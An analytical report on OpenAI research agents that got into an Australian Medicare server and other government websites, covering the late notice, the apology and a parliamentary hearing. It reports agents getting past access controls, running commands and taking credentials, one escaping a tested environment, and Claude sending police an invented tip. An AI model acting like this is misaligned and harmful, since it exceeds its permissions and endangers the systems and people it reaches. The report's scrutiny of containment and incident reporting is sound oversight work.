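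"Misalignment" may be the wrong word if nobody had told the agents what was off limits. An agent with a vague instruction to find a number might have misjudged what it was allowed to do. Some of the Hugging Face agents did know better, because they wrote as much. The Medicare agent may have known too, but only its reasoning could establish that. Either way, the word should not obscure OpenAI's part in the behavior, since the company chose the tasks and designed the rewards.

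Casar blames the company's security. In his view, OpenAI's answers to Congress revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", and he noted that evaluations continued after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The second criticism is fair about the first alert. After the second alert, OpenAI took the affected service offline, but it restarted the evaluations two days later.

Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Australian servers, but not why they tried to get past access controls. Good isolation is also hard to achieve, since the Hugging Face agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had tested. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

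Jason Kwon told the joint committee that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in website safeguards, Information Age reported. Weak security explains why the agent got into the Medicare server while the attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare mostly failed, but it explains very little else. If the Medicare server had been secure, the agent might have tried another. OpenAI's agents also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company with a professional security team.

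A more secure Medicare service would have protected only that service. Fully isolating the agents from the internet and giving them only stored pages would have protected every Australian agency, however badly the agents behaved. A model that stopped at access controls would have protected them too, even with live internet access. OpenAI was responsible for both of these broader fixes, so most of the blame belongs with the company, whatever the agencies should have done about their own servers.

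Isolation is the more urgent of those two fixes for research, because engineers can test whether a connection is closed much more easily than they can test what a model will do when it gets stuck. But isolation won't work for the agents OpenAI sells, because customers want those to use the live web.

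## How OpenAI told Australia and what officials did with the notice

Australians heard about the Medicare access 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 29 to tell Services Australia. The government then had OpenAI's email for 14 days before Albanese spoke to reporters. OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days, or 86 per cent, and for about two-thirds of the 43 days after it noticed the access.

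The best evidence of how the government handled the notice is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Katy Gallagher tabled on 23 November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. Information Age used them to compile a timeline that is precise to the minute in places. The pages are much less precise about OpenAI, whose security team had documented the access "by" 12 August. Several other dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's apology and reports by The Guardian and was published seven weeks before the documents were tabled.

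| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access | Days since the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent enters the Medicare statistics service | 0 | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the access by this date | 54 | – |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia and tells Victoria's health department about its case | 83 | 0 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 | 1 |
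| 14 September | They start checking whether the flaw is real | 87 | 4 |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 | 5 |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau about its case | 91 | 8 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the access | 92 | 9 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 | 12 |
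| 24 September | Albanese's disclosure reaches Australia, and OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its case | 97 | 14 |

Some press accounts report a gap of 84 days between the access and the email. That figure runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day.

### The 29 days before the email

When the story broke, an OpenAI spokesperson said the notice was late because the company had not known about the access until August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). That explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the remaining 29. OpenAI has since dated the discovery to "mid-August", which would shorten those 29 days by a few, but the internal record is better evidence than a rounded date.

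During some of this time, OpenAI could easily reach senior people in the Australian government. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman met Richard Marles in September and, by Marles's account, said nothing about the agents' access to government websites. OpenAI's security team had known about that access for at least 20 days when they met.

Altman may not have known about the breach when he met one of the Australian government's leaders. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon later told the joint committee that OpenAI's internal communication about the breach "could have been much better". If Altman did know, he didn't mention the intrusion into the government's server at the meeting. Otherwise, nobody had briefed him beforehand, even though OpenAI had been reviewing its old runs since July to find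 such cases. This second explanation is less damning and probably more likely, since security staff tend not to brief the chief executive on something they regard as a technical matter.

The date of the meeting also matters for judging Marles. The Prime Minister's office did not learn of the access until about 19 September. If Marles met Altman between 10 September and that date, Services Australia already had the email, and Marles's own government had not told him either.

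### A message to the public inbox

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, Canberra time, which was 9.42 on Wednesday morning in San Francisco. It went to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. Bot Mutiny says the email had five paragraphs and named the affected statistics page and a CSV report (a table stored as plain text). OpenAI described how its model had got the server to carry out instructions, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

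The sign-off drew a lot of ridicule. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* calls the message an oddly casual apology for such a serious security problem. But security teams routinely write to each other this way, and a more solemn message to the same inbox would have gone unread for just as long.

Albanese's better complaint was about the channel OpenAI used to give notice. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) opens with the use of a public inbox, and Forlini quotes Albanese calling both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. Albanese had told Altman so that day, while both were in New York for the United Nations meetings.

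White reports that Kwon explained the route by saying staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. This explanation has some merit, because the people who read a security inbox can repair the server, and a letter to a minister's office might have taken days to reach them. Organisations set up such addresses so that outsiders don't have to guess whom to write to.

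The shared inbox was a reasonable place to start, but the message was important, and OpenAI should have made sure that somebody read it. Its Sydney office could have telephoned, and OpenAI could also have written to the Australian Signals Directorate. Kwon agreed at the hearing that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate.

### Fourteen days inside the government

Services Australia's cyber security team checked the inbox once a day. It found OpenAI's email during its "daily sweep" at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it. A daily check should find any message within about 24 hours, so the team either missed the email in Thursday's sweep or did that sweep before the email arrived at 2.42 am, which seems unlikely.

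The team began triage on Friday afternoon, which means deciding how urgent a report is and who should deal with it. Information Age's timeline next lists Monday 14 September, when staff started "initial validation" to establish whether the flaw existed. That day Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Work to fix and harden the system was also under way, and analysts in the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre continued investigating overnight.

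The weekend delay is hard to excuse because the operation centre is staffed around the clock. It is sensible to check a report before acting on it, since anyone can write to a public inbox and many reported flaws turn out not to exist. But this report named the page and described the technique, so a tester could presumably have tried it on Friday evening. If the technique worked, an outsider could have run commands on a government server all weekend.

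On Tuesday 15 September, the team confirmed a vulnerability with help from penetration testers. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to Bot Mutiny. In early October, Bot Mutiny wrote that its sources did not explain why the notification had taken five days. The documents tabled in November suggest it took that long because the email lay unread for a day and a half, a weekend passed, and staff then wanted to be sure the flaw was real before they told anyone outside the agency.

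About four more days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator (the official who leads the federal response to major cyber incidents) and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Information Age says this was nine days after OpenAI's email, which points to Saturday 19 September. This delay is harder to explain than the previous one. The AI Safety Institute was best placed to see why an agent getting into a government server was more than a website fault, but it heard no earlier than the Prime Minister's office.

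Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered supporting evidence and a week after the agency's own staff had confirmed the flaw. This probably held up the investigation more than any of the government's other delays. The server's logs could show what requests had arrived, but only OpenAI could say what the agent had been trying to do and which files it had kept. Officials may have wanted to examine their own logs before hearing the company's version, which is good practice when the company is at fault, but they could have asked for OpenAI's records at the same time.

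Two days later the matter was public. SBS News published its story at 7.14 am Canberra time on 24 September, which was the afternoon of 23 September in New York.

Some of the delay over those 14 days was in the public's interest, because announcing a hole in a server before closing it gives others a chance to use it. That reason weakened as the repairs progressed, and the documents show another concern as well. Information Age reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They may have been concerned about the server, their minister, or both. The announcement came five days after the Prime Minister's office learned of the access. That is not long for a government to check the facts and prepare an announcement, particularly when it had started asking OpenAI questions only on about the fourth day.

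The government's delay also did less damage than OpenAI's. For the 29 days before the email, the only people known to have been aware of the flaw were at OpenAI, and they could not repair a server in Australia. After 11 September, the people who could repair it knew about the flaw, and by the 14th they were working on it.

### Separate notices to separate agencies

OpenAI told two of the four agencies covered by its apology, Services Australia and Victoria's health department, about their cases on 10 September. It told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. If OpenAI had found all four cases by 12 August, it took 37 days to tell the bureau and 43 to tell the institute.

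OpenAI at first considered the institute's case too minor to disclose, but evidently changed its mind. The notice came within about a day of Transluce publishing evidence that agents had tried to hack the institute's website, and on the same day that Albanese's announcement made news in Australia. Forlini reports that Albanese already knew of two other health organisations and one concerned with crime statistics. So OpenAI either told the federal government about the institute before formally telling the institute, or told both within hours of each other.

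OpenAI wrote to each agency separately, which made the pattern harder to see. On the morning of 10 September, Services Australia had a message about a flaw in one of its web pages, and a state department in Melbourne had one about its own exposed key. Each looks like a local problem that the agency's technical staff could handle alone. Only OpenAI could have compared the two messages that morning. An official who saw both would have realised that OpenAI's agents were getting into Australian government systems more generally, and that somebody should ask which others they had visited.

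OpenAI could have done this by sending a single notice to the Australian Signals Directorate and copying in the agencies. The directorate would then have heard on the first day instead of the sixth, and it would have mattered less how the government passed the notice along internally.

### A vulnerability report or a breach notice

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". Organisations handle reports of flaws differently from reports of intrusions, so the wording has practical consequences.

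Security researchers who find a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, normally follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair (90 days is a common limit) and only then publish the details. Because the researcher is doing the owner a favour, the tone is usually friendly, and researchers seldom face a deadline for sending the first message. In return, owners expect them to stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and to leave the data alone.

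After a breach, the owner needs to find out what the intruder took, keep the logs, change any passwords the intruder might have seen and tell anyone else affected. The customary deadlines are much shorter and run from discovery. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gave organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, and allowed them to supply the details in stages. No personal data is known to have been involved at Services Australia, so this is only a comparison, but the reasons for speed are much the same.

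| | Vulnerability report | Breach notice | OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sender | A researcher who found a flaw | The organisation whose system or data was affected | The company whose model had exploited the flaw |
| Main news | A flaw exists | Someone has got in | Both, presented as the first |
| Usual recipient | The owner's security team | Managers, regulators and the people affected | A public inbox for security reports |
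| Usual timing | No fixed deadline | Hours or days after discovery | 29 days after OpenAI's internal record |

OpenAI had to report a breach, including the flaw its model had used. According to the company, the model had run commands on the server and read and written files there. The model had not been testing security for anyone, and it kept using the flaw after establishing that the flaw worked. A researcher who did the same would have trouble claiming the protection organisations usually offer people who report problems in good faith.

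The email described the file reading and the test file, so OpenAI did not conceal any of this from Services Australia. But the email opened by saying that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, the way a researcher would introduce a discovery. Anyone skimming the inbox could easily have taken it for a report of a bug found by an AI tool that looks for them. When McDonald alerted the other executives four days later, the subject was still "a potential vulnerability".

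That framing probably explains much of the government's slow response. Until 15 September, Services Australia roughly followed a normal procedure for a newly reported flaw, which is to check the inbox daily, verify the claim and repair the server before telling anyone senior. The right response to an intrusion by a foreign company's software is to call the company at once and tell the Australian Signals Directorate. The agency can't blame the wording entirely, because a security specialist who read to the end of the second quoted sentence would have known that an outsider had been reading files on the server.

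Neither practice quite fits the case. The rules for breaches are mostly written for victims who find out first and have to tell other people. Here the party responsible for the intrusion found out first and had to tell the victim, which rarely happens. At the hearing, Kwon cited "the novelty of this situation", which was a fair point about the choice of procedure but a weaker excuse for the delay. Under either practice, someone who knows that a stranger can run commands on a government server has good reason to say so promptly.

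### Whether to wait for the full facts

OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Kwon similarly told the joint committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, Information Age reported.

This is sometimes a legitimate reason. Early findings are often wrong, and a company checking billions of runs could have sent many warnings about agents that had only read a public table. Each warning would have taken some agency a few days of work. A mistaken warning about Medicare could also have leaked and needlessly frightened people about their health records.

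OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was late and still incomplete. OpenAI waited 29 days, then sent a five-paragraph email that offered the evidence on request. Within three weeks, it had to revise the email's assurance about credentials.

OpenAI could not have completed the investigation alone. It had its agent's side of the session, but Services Australia had the server logs and knew which files were meant to be public. The Victorian case was similar, because whether the access was allowed depended solely on the agency's own policies. A company in this position cannot get all the facts before it contacts the agency, because the agency holds some of them.

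Delay also creates risks that grow over time. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it while it remained open. Many organisations delete old server logs on a schedule, so a late notice can arrive after the evidence is gone. An agency also can't cancel a credential it doesn't know was stolen. OpenAI first publicly listed the Medicare credentials 102 days after the access. If any of them was a working database password, it may have stayed valid for much of that time.

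A useful first message needs only the page's address, the time and method of access, what remains uncertain, and a telephone number. OpenAI presumably had most of that when it documented the incident in August. It could have sent details as investigators confirmed them, and waited to make a statement about credentials until someone had read the records carefully. Most of the risk in early notice comes from overstating the evidence, which a company can avoid by labelling its guesses.

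The EU's AI Act gives a rough idea of how soon a regulator might expect to hear about an incident. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. However, the Act gave Services Australia no right to a notice, and the Medicare access might not have met its definition of a serious incident.

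OpenAI was able to report an agent incident to a government body. On 7 September, three days before the email to Services Australia, the European Commission confirmed it had received the company's report about the German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so it may have been late as well. But that report went to a regulator, while OpenAI sent its notice about an Australian government server to an inbox for tip-offs.

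OpenAI had changed its approach by the time it found the New South Wales parks case at the end of September, and it gave notice after reviewing the case for 48 hours instead of 29 days.

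## The written apology and the hearing of 6 October

OpenAI published its written apology to Australia on 29 September, and Jason Kwon apologised in person to the joint committee in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon's opening statement repeated much of the written apology but described the models' conduct differently. Under the committee's questioning, OpenAI then made blunter admissions about the late notice.

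### How Kwon came to testify

The head of a Senate inquiry said on Sunday 27 September that the inquiry had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). White reports that both companies declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on Thursday 1 October, citing short notice, and that the hearing did not take place.

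Four days was short notice. A witness from California would have needed most of a day to travel, and OpenAI was still finding new cases, including the one at the New South Wales parks service. But this doesn't explain why Sam Altman also didn't attend on 6 October, nine days after the Senate inquiry's call. Pearlman reports that Altman declined, without giving a reason. Altman does speak to political bodies about AI. A photograph in Stanciuc's article shows him briefing the United Nations Security Council in New York on 23 September, the day Albanese disclosed the Medicare access in the same city.

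The committee missed some evidence because Altman was absent. He could have said firsthand whether he knew about the access when he met Richard Marles in September. Kwon, as chief strategy officer, was well placed to make commitments for the company but less able to explain what its security staff had done. Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and its international special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich. Someone in Orr's role at OpenAI might have known who wrote and who approved the email to Services Australia.

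OpenAI released Kwon's opening statement before the hearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Kwon also spoke briefly to reporters outside. Pearlman reported that he told them, "I am sorry for what happened," and took no questions.

### "Not authorised" and "not directed"

In its written apology, OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". In its opening statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI instead said "in ways they were not directed to". Most of the surrounding words stayed the same, so the change was probably deliberate.

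An action can be authorised, meaning permitted, without being directed, meaning instructed. An employee whose manager asks for a sales figure may open the company's price list without being told to, and nobody would object. An employee who picks the lock on a colleague's filing cabinet has neither instruction nor permission. Both actions are "not directed", but only the second is "not authorised".

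The difference between "not directed" and "not authorised" is larger for an AI agent, because nobody directs its individual steps. OpenAI asked for a spending figure and left the model to choose which pages to open and which programs to write, so "not directed" literally applies to almost everything the agent did, including reading the public tables. Saying "not directed" amounts to denying that OpenAI sent its agent to break in, without admitting that the agent broke any rule. Saying "not authorised" does admit that it broke a rule, but leaves open whether the missing permission was OpenAI's or the website owners'.

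Kwon's opening statement says less about permission than the written apology does, but it accepts blame for more of the cases. Referring to the access to Australian government websites in general, he said, "That should not have happened." The written apology has a similar sentence, which Gibson reproduces, but it covers only the access to Services Australia. The difference matters for the Victorian health department. In September OpenAI had called it "unclear" how much of the department's material its agents should have been able to reach, but a week later Kwon made no exception for Victoria.

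Legal caution could explain the new phrase. Computer crime laws usually depend on whether access was unauthorised, and Information Age reported on the day of the hearing that the federal government was considering whether OpenAI had broken any. A lawyer would prefer "directed" because it leaves open whether OpenAI had permission and suggests that the company never intended the access.

If this was the purpose, the change came too late, because anyone could already read the first wording on OpenAI's website. It was also odd to change the wording for the hearing, where an admission was safer than in a blog post. Under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, courts generally cannot use evidence given to a committee against the person or company that gave it, though this protection might not extend to a statement that OpenAI had already given to the press.

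A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI said "not directed" because people who hear that a company's software got into a government server will first want to know whether the company told it to. The press reports include no explanation from OpenAI, and the evidence doesn't favour either reading by much.

OpenAI's apology for its own conduct hardly changed between the two texts. Both say the company "should have handled our response better". Pearlman quotes Kwon as saying "responsibilities" instead of "response", which would be a wider admission. Other reports have "response", so Pearlman may have misheard.

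Kwon was more specific when members questioned him. He said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Information Age also reports that OpenAI told the committee it "fell short" in its responses to the incidents, but it quotes only those two words, and they are not in the passages of the opening statement that the press published.

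### Why OpenAI used a public inbox and waited

The published accounts of the questioning are news reports, and most quote Kwon's answers without naming the member who asked the question. The only members named in the exchanges with OpenAI are Jo Briskey, the chair, and Andrew Hastie of the opposition.

Kwon explained the use of the public inbox by saying that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". He did not identify these people, at least in White's account. He began with "I think", which suggests that he was reconstructing their reasons. Information Age's timeline attributes the email to OpenAI's security team, which is consistent with his answer.

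OpenAI was probably not trying to keep the matter quiet, since a company that wanted to hide the breach could simply have sent nothing.

That explanation clears the security team of concealment but reflects less well on OpenAI's senior management. Security staff are supposed to treat a server flaw as a technical problem. Somebody above them should have noticed that the server belonged to a foreign government, in a country where OpenAI was planning a large computing campus. Kwon's concession that internal communication "could have been much better" presumably refers to this. The reports do not give the date he learned of the access.

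Kwon cited the novelty of the situation, which is a weak excuse for the delay. OpenAI had started searching for other victims in July, after the Hugging Face breach, and could have decided then how to tell them.

Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use several channels so that "multiple members and aspects of government" would hear. The second lesson may be more useful, because a partial warning sent only to the inbox would still have waited for the daily sweep.

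### "Not super-sophisticated"

Kwon called the access to Services Australia "not super-sophisticated", which might reassure people who feared that AI agents could defeat any government defence. If the agent exploited a common kind of flaw, ordinary security work would have kept it out, and Australia's better-protected systems were probably never at risk from it.

But it is also worrying that an unsophisticated intrusion went unnoticed for almost three months. If a research agent could run commands on the server without expert skills, a moderately skilled person could too, and Services Australia might not have noticed that person either. Kwon similarly told the committee that others might do intentionally what OpenAI's agent had done by accident, and argued that Australian organisations should therefore spend more on protecting their websites.

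The advice was sound, but it was awkward coming from OpenAI, which sells AI models to the people who defend websites. In its written apology a week earlier, the company had also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a fund for cyber defence. A member could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI stood to gain from the spending it recommended. The advice also shifted some attention to Services Australia, although Kwon was there to answer for OpenAI.

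Kwon said agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here." OpenAI started the Medicare agent's session on purpose, gave the agent a question and access to the internet, and failed to foresee what it would do next. "Accidental" is a fair description of the company's intentions, but it obscures the fact that the incident followed from choices about how to set up the research.

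Pearlman reports that Kwon also said safety would take "a collective effort of like-minded countries as well as organisations". The Straits Times reports that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking for a global effort to strengthen defences against AI threats. International defences would be useful against criminals who use AI agents, but they are less relevant to an agent that OpenAI ran itself, because OpenAI could have stopped it without any country's help.

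Even like-minded countries do not entirely agree on human control of AI. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, from late October, notes that Australia had joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. The United States, OpenAI's home country, had not signed on.

### Promises about later incidents

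Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future tell affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and would update them regularly. He could point to the parks service case, which OpenAI had reported to the state government within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

In the Medicare case, the promise would have shortened only the last 29 days of the delay. To shorten the 54 days before that, OpenAI has to detect incidents as they happen, and Kwon told the committee that the company had added real-time monitoring for this purpose.

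It is also unclear when the reporting period starts. An AI system may flag a run as suspicious days or weeks before an investigator opens it, and the investigator may need more time to decide that something improper happened. A company that counts from that decision can truthfully say it reported the case at once. The parks case has the same ambiguity, because the 48 hours run from when OpenAI considered the case found, while the agent's visit was in June.

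Kwon said OpenAI knew of no Australian incidents beyond those already public. "If we find more we will obviously adjust our approach," he added. His statement about known incidents was accurate only as of 6 October, since the review was far from finished.

According to Information Age, Kwon also told the committee that the share of OpenAI's total computing power used to improve model alignment, and so help prevent such incidents, had "substantially increased", to a "low double-digit percentage".

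The figure is hard to assess without the earlier one, which the report does not give. An increase from 8 per cent to 11 per cent would be modest, while an increase from 1 per cent would mean the company has changed its priorities. A company can also count much of its ordinary product work as "alignment", because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. It is also unclear whether the total includes the thousands of chips that search OpenAI's old records.

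### Support for mandatory reporting

The federal government was considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cyber security incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome such a law. He said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", and that it should probably have been "talking to more people about how to do that well".

For at least 29 days, OpenAI alone decided what counted as an incident, how serious it was, whom to tell and when. By Kwon's account, it was making up the rules as it went, with little outside advice. A legal duty to report would at least have set a deadline and specified whom to notify.

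Support for mandatory reporting in general commits a company to little, however. Almost everything depends on the details:

- whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally
- whether it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones
- whether the deadline runs from the incident, the first alert or the end of an investigation
- what happens to a company that misses the deadline

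OpenAI could welcome a law that covered only released products and confirmed intrusions, but that law would not have applied to the Medicare access, because an internal-only model was responsible. The reports of the hearing do not record Kwon's position on any of these details. A company in OpenAI's position also has its own reasons to want a legal duty, because it would bind competitors too, and a company that met the deadline could answer its critics by pointing to the law.

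Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, was sceptical of such appeals for new rules. At a recent online event separate from the hearing, she said many AI companies were calling for more regulation when they "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". In White's report, she said existing cyber security frameworks were directly relevant to the work of leading AI companies, but the companies had largely ignored them.

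Kind has a point about the notice to Services Australia. OpenAI did not need a new law to know that it should promptly tell a server's owner about an intrusion. Her argument is weaker for the reporting duty, because most breach rules place duties on the victim of a breach rather than on whoever caused it. An existing Australian law could cover OpenAI's conduct without obliging the company to report it.

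### Evidence from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic testified that its review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems, an uncomfortable comparison for OpenAI. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," Orr told the committee. He added that Anthropic would have told the government about any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI.

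A search that finds nothing is better evidence against many incidents than against one. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose Anthropic's search had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each intrusion by its models. It would miss a single intrusion half the time, but it would miss all of five, about as many as OpenAI had found in Australia, only about 3 per cent of the time. The transcripts Anthropic searched therefore probably did not contain a pattern of such incidents, but the search could easily have missed one.

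The calculation is too favorable to Anthropic if its search could not detect some kinds of intrusion, such as those by agents working through third-party browsing services, because five of those would be no easier to find than one. Anthropic and OpenAI each searched their own records, and the committee could not check either company's results.

The search also had a known gap because it could not cover customers' use under Anthropic's "zero data retention" policy. Under such policies, a developer does not store its model's inputs and outputs. Businesses with confidential data like this because the developer cannot leak or misuse text it has not stored, but the developer also cannot search that text later. If a customer's agent covered by the policy had done on an Australian website what OpenAI's did, Anthropic would have no transcript to review.

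A law that requires companies to report what they discover will produce few reports about customers' agents if the companies keep no records of those agents. Lawmakers could require companies to keep records for longer, but customers would lose some privacy, and the stored text would be a target for thieves.

Three days after the hearing, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Orr's claim about speed may still have been right, because it concerned how quickly Anthropic would give notice once it knew of a breach, and most of the two months may have passed before it noticed. But most of OpenAI's delay also came before it noticed, and the Philadelphia police and Services Australia both had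 to wait for the company involved to detect the problem and then report it.

Bleich told the committee that recent incidents had shown some AI risks "are no longer theoretical" and that safeguards had to advance with the technology. Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed mandatory reporting.

Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), and Bot Mutiny lists both among the companies due to give evidence that afternoon. Press reports of the hearing include none of their testimony. Google's testimony would have been worth hearing because, as The Straits Times notes, its Gemini model had got into several systems by guessing login credentials. The committee could have asked whether Google had searched its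 records for visits to Australian government websites. Copyright took up much of the morning. Bleich called it "technically impossible" to license everything used in training, and Annabelle Herd of the Australian Recording Industry Association warned that artists would become "roadkill".

### What the questions left open

Near the end of Kwon's testimony, Hastie asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI would benefit them and that Australia should work with companies like OpenAI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change, and said AI "does have the potential to deliver great benefits to everyday people".

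Hastie was an unlikely person to offer OpenAI a chance to advertise, because he had helped propose the committee and was the opposition's spokesman on industry and "sovereign capability", roughly a country's ability to provide important things for itself. His question fell within the committee's remit, which includes living standards and productivity. It may also have been a test, since climate research would not much comfort parents worried about a Medicare intrusion. But time was short, with four companies due to appear in one afternoon, and several questions about the access itself apparently went unasked or unanswered.

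Witnesses before Australian committees can take a question on notice, which means promising a written answer later. None of the published reports mentions Kwon doing so. The table lists some of the questions still open after the hearing.

| Question | What OpenAI had said by 6 October | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When did Altman learn of the Medicare access? | Kwon said only that internal communication "could have been much better" | None reported |
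| Who sent the email to a public inbox? | "People" who saw a technical situation | Information Age identifies OpenAI's security team as the sender |
| Which credentials did the agent retrieve? | The written apology lists "credentials" without describing them | None reported |
| Was the Medicare session training or evaluation? | "Training and evaluation", for the June incidents as a group | None reported |

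The question about credentials mattered most for security. A member could have asked Kwon why OpenAI had changed its account of the credentials, what they gave access to, and whether OpenAI had deleted its copies. The answers might have been too sensitive for a public hearing, but committees can take evidence in private.

### Reactions to the apology

Albanese, the most important critic, softened after the written apology, and he had practical reasons to do so. His government wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia, and it needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agents had done. Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent had "scaled the fence" to reach part of the Medicare portal, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). That image implies a barrier and a decision to climb it, and neither of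 OpenAI's apologies describes the access in those terms.

Briskey's "utterly unacceptable" was the harshest reported comment from a committee member, but it did not contradict Kwon, who had himself called the response inadequate. One advantage of a full apology for the company was that members who came to extract an admission already had it, and headline writers the next day could only repeat what OpenAI had conceded.

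Pearlman was unconvinced, writing that until AI companies can secure their technology and handle breaches reliably, "all the public may hear is a succession of apologies". His impatience is partly justified, because OpenAI had already apologised in writing a week earlier, on the same day that it disclosed another Australian case.

Des Viranna, head of advisory and AI at Altis Consulting, told Dynamic Business that OpenAI's commitments were welcome but had come "only when a parliament asked for them". This is a little unfair, because OpenAI set out many of its changes in the written apology, a week before the joint committee questioned Kwon, and had already applied its faster notice to the parks case. But the apology came five days after Albanese's disclosure and two days after the Senate inquiry called for Altman. OpenAI had known about the access since August without announcing any of this,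 so Viranna is right that it acted under public pressure.

Viranna concludes that businesses have to build their own protections instead of waiting for regulators or technology companies, a conclusion that also suits a firm that sells advice on the subject. That approach would have done little to help Services Australia in September, when only OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

Others thought an apology was the wrong remedy and called for legal consequences, Information Age reported. In November the Labor government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

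## What OpenAI changed and the agents it launched at DevDay

OpenAI promised six main changes after the Australian incidents. It announced most of them in its written apology, and Jason Kwon added some detail at the hearing a week later. Between the apology and the hearing, OpenAI used DevDay, its annual developer conference, to launch personal agents that work on the live web.

Only the first change in the table would have kept the agents off all the Australian websites.

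| Change | Likely effect in June | Evidence by early December that OpenAI carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cached content in place of live internet access | No agent reaches an Australian server | OpenAI's own statement |
| Monitoring that alerts staff | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access within hours or days | OpenAI's own statement |
| Staff able to stop training at once | The Medicare session may end early | Kwon's testimony |
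| Prompt and direct notice | Agencies hear about four weeks sooner | The New South Wales parks case |
| Expert taskforce | None | Announced, but apparently no members or report made public |
| Credits for cyber defence | An agency might find its own flaw first | Announced, but apparently no Australian recipient named |

### Stored pages in place of the live web

An agent that receives only cached content can still find an exposed key in a saved page, but it can't send the key to the system that accepts it. The instructions that worked on the Medicare server would also have failed, because a saved page can't execute them.

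This protection works only if the cache never forwards requests to live sites and agents use it in every environment where they do research. An earlier OpenAI cache did forward requests to live sites in May. The apology, as Smalley and Greig quote it, refers to "these research environments", so other environments may still have live access.

The agents' activity may have continued after OpenAI discovered the Australian cases. Transluce found scans resembling their earlier activity as late as 16 September, a month after that discovery, but could not prove who was responsible for the scans. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, wrote on 29 September that OpenAI's agents were "continuing" to hack websites during training, though that may only mean that old cases kept coming to light.

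OpenAI's description of the restriction also changed during September. Early in the month, it told two members of the US Congress that it had made internet access more difficult for models during safety testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). By the end of the month, it was telling Australians that it had blocked live access. Either OpenAI had tightened the restriction or the two statements were about different environments.

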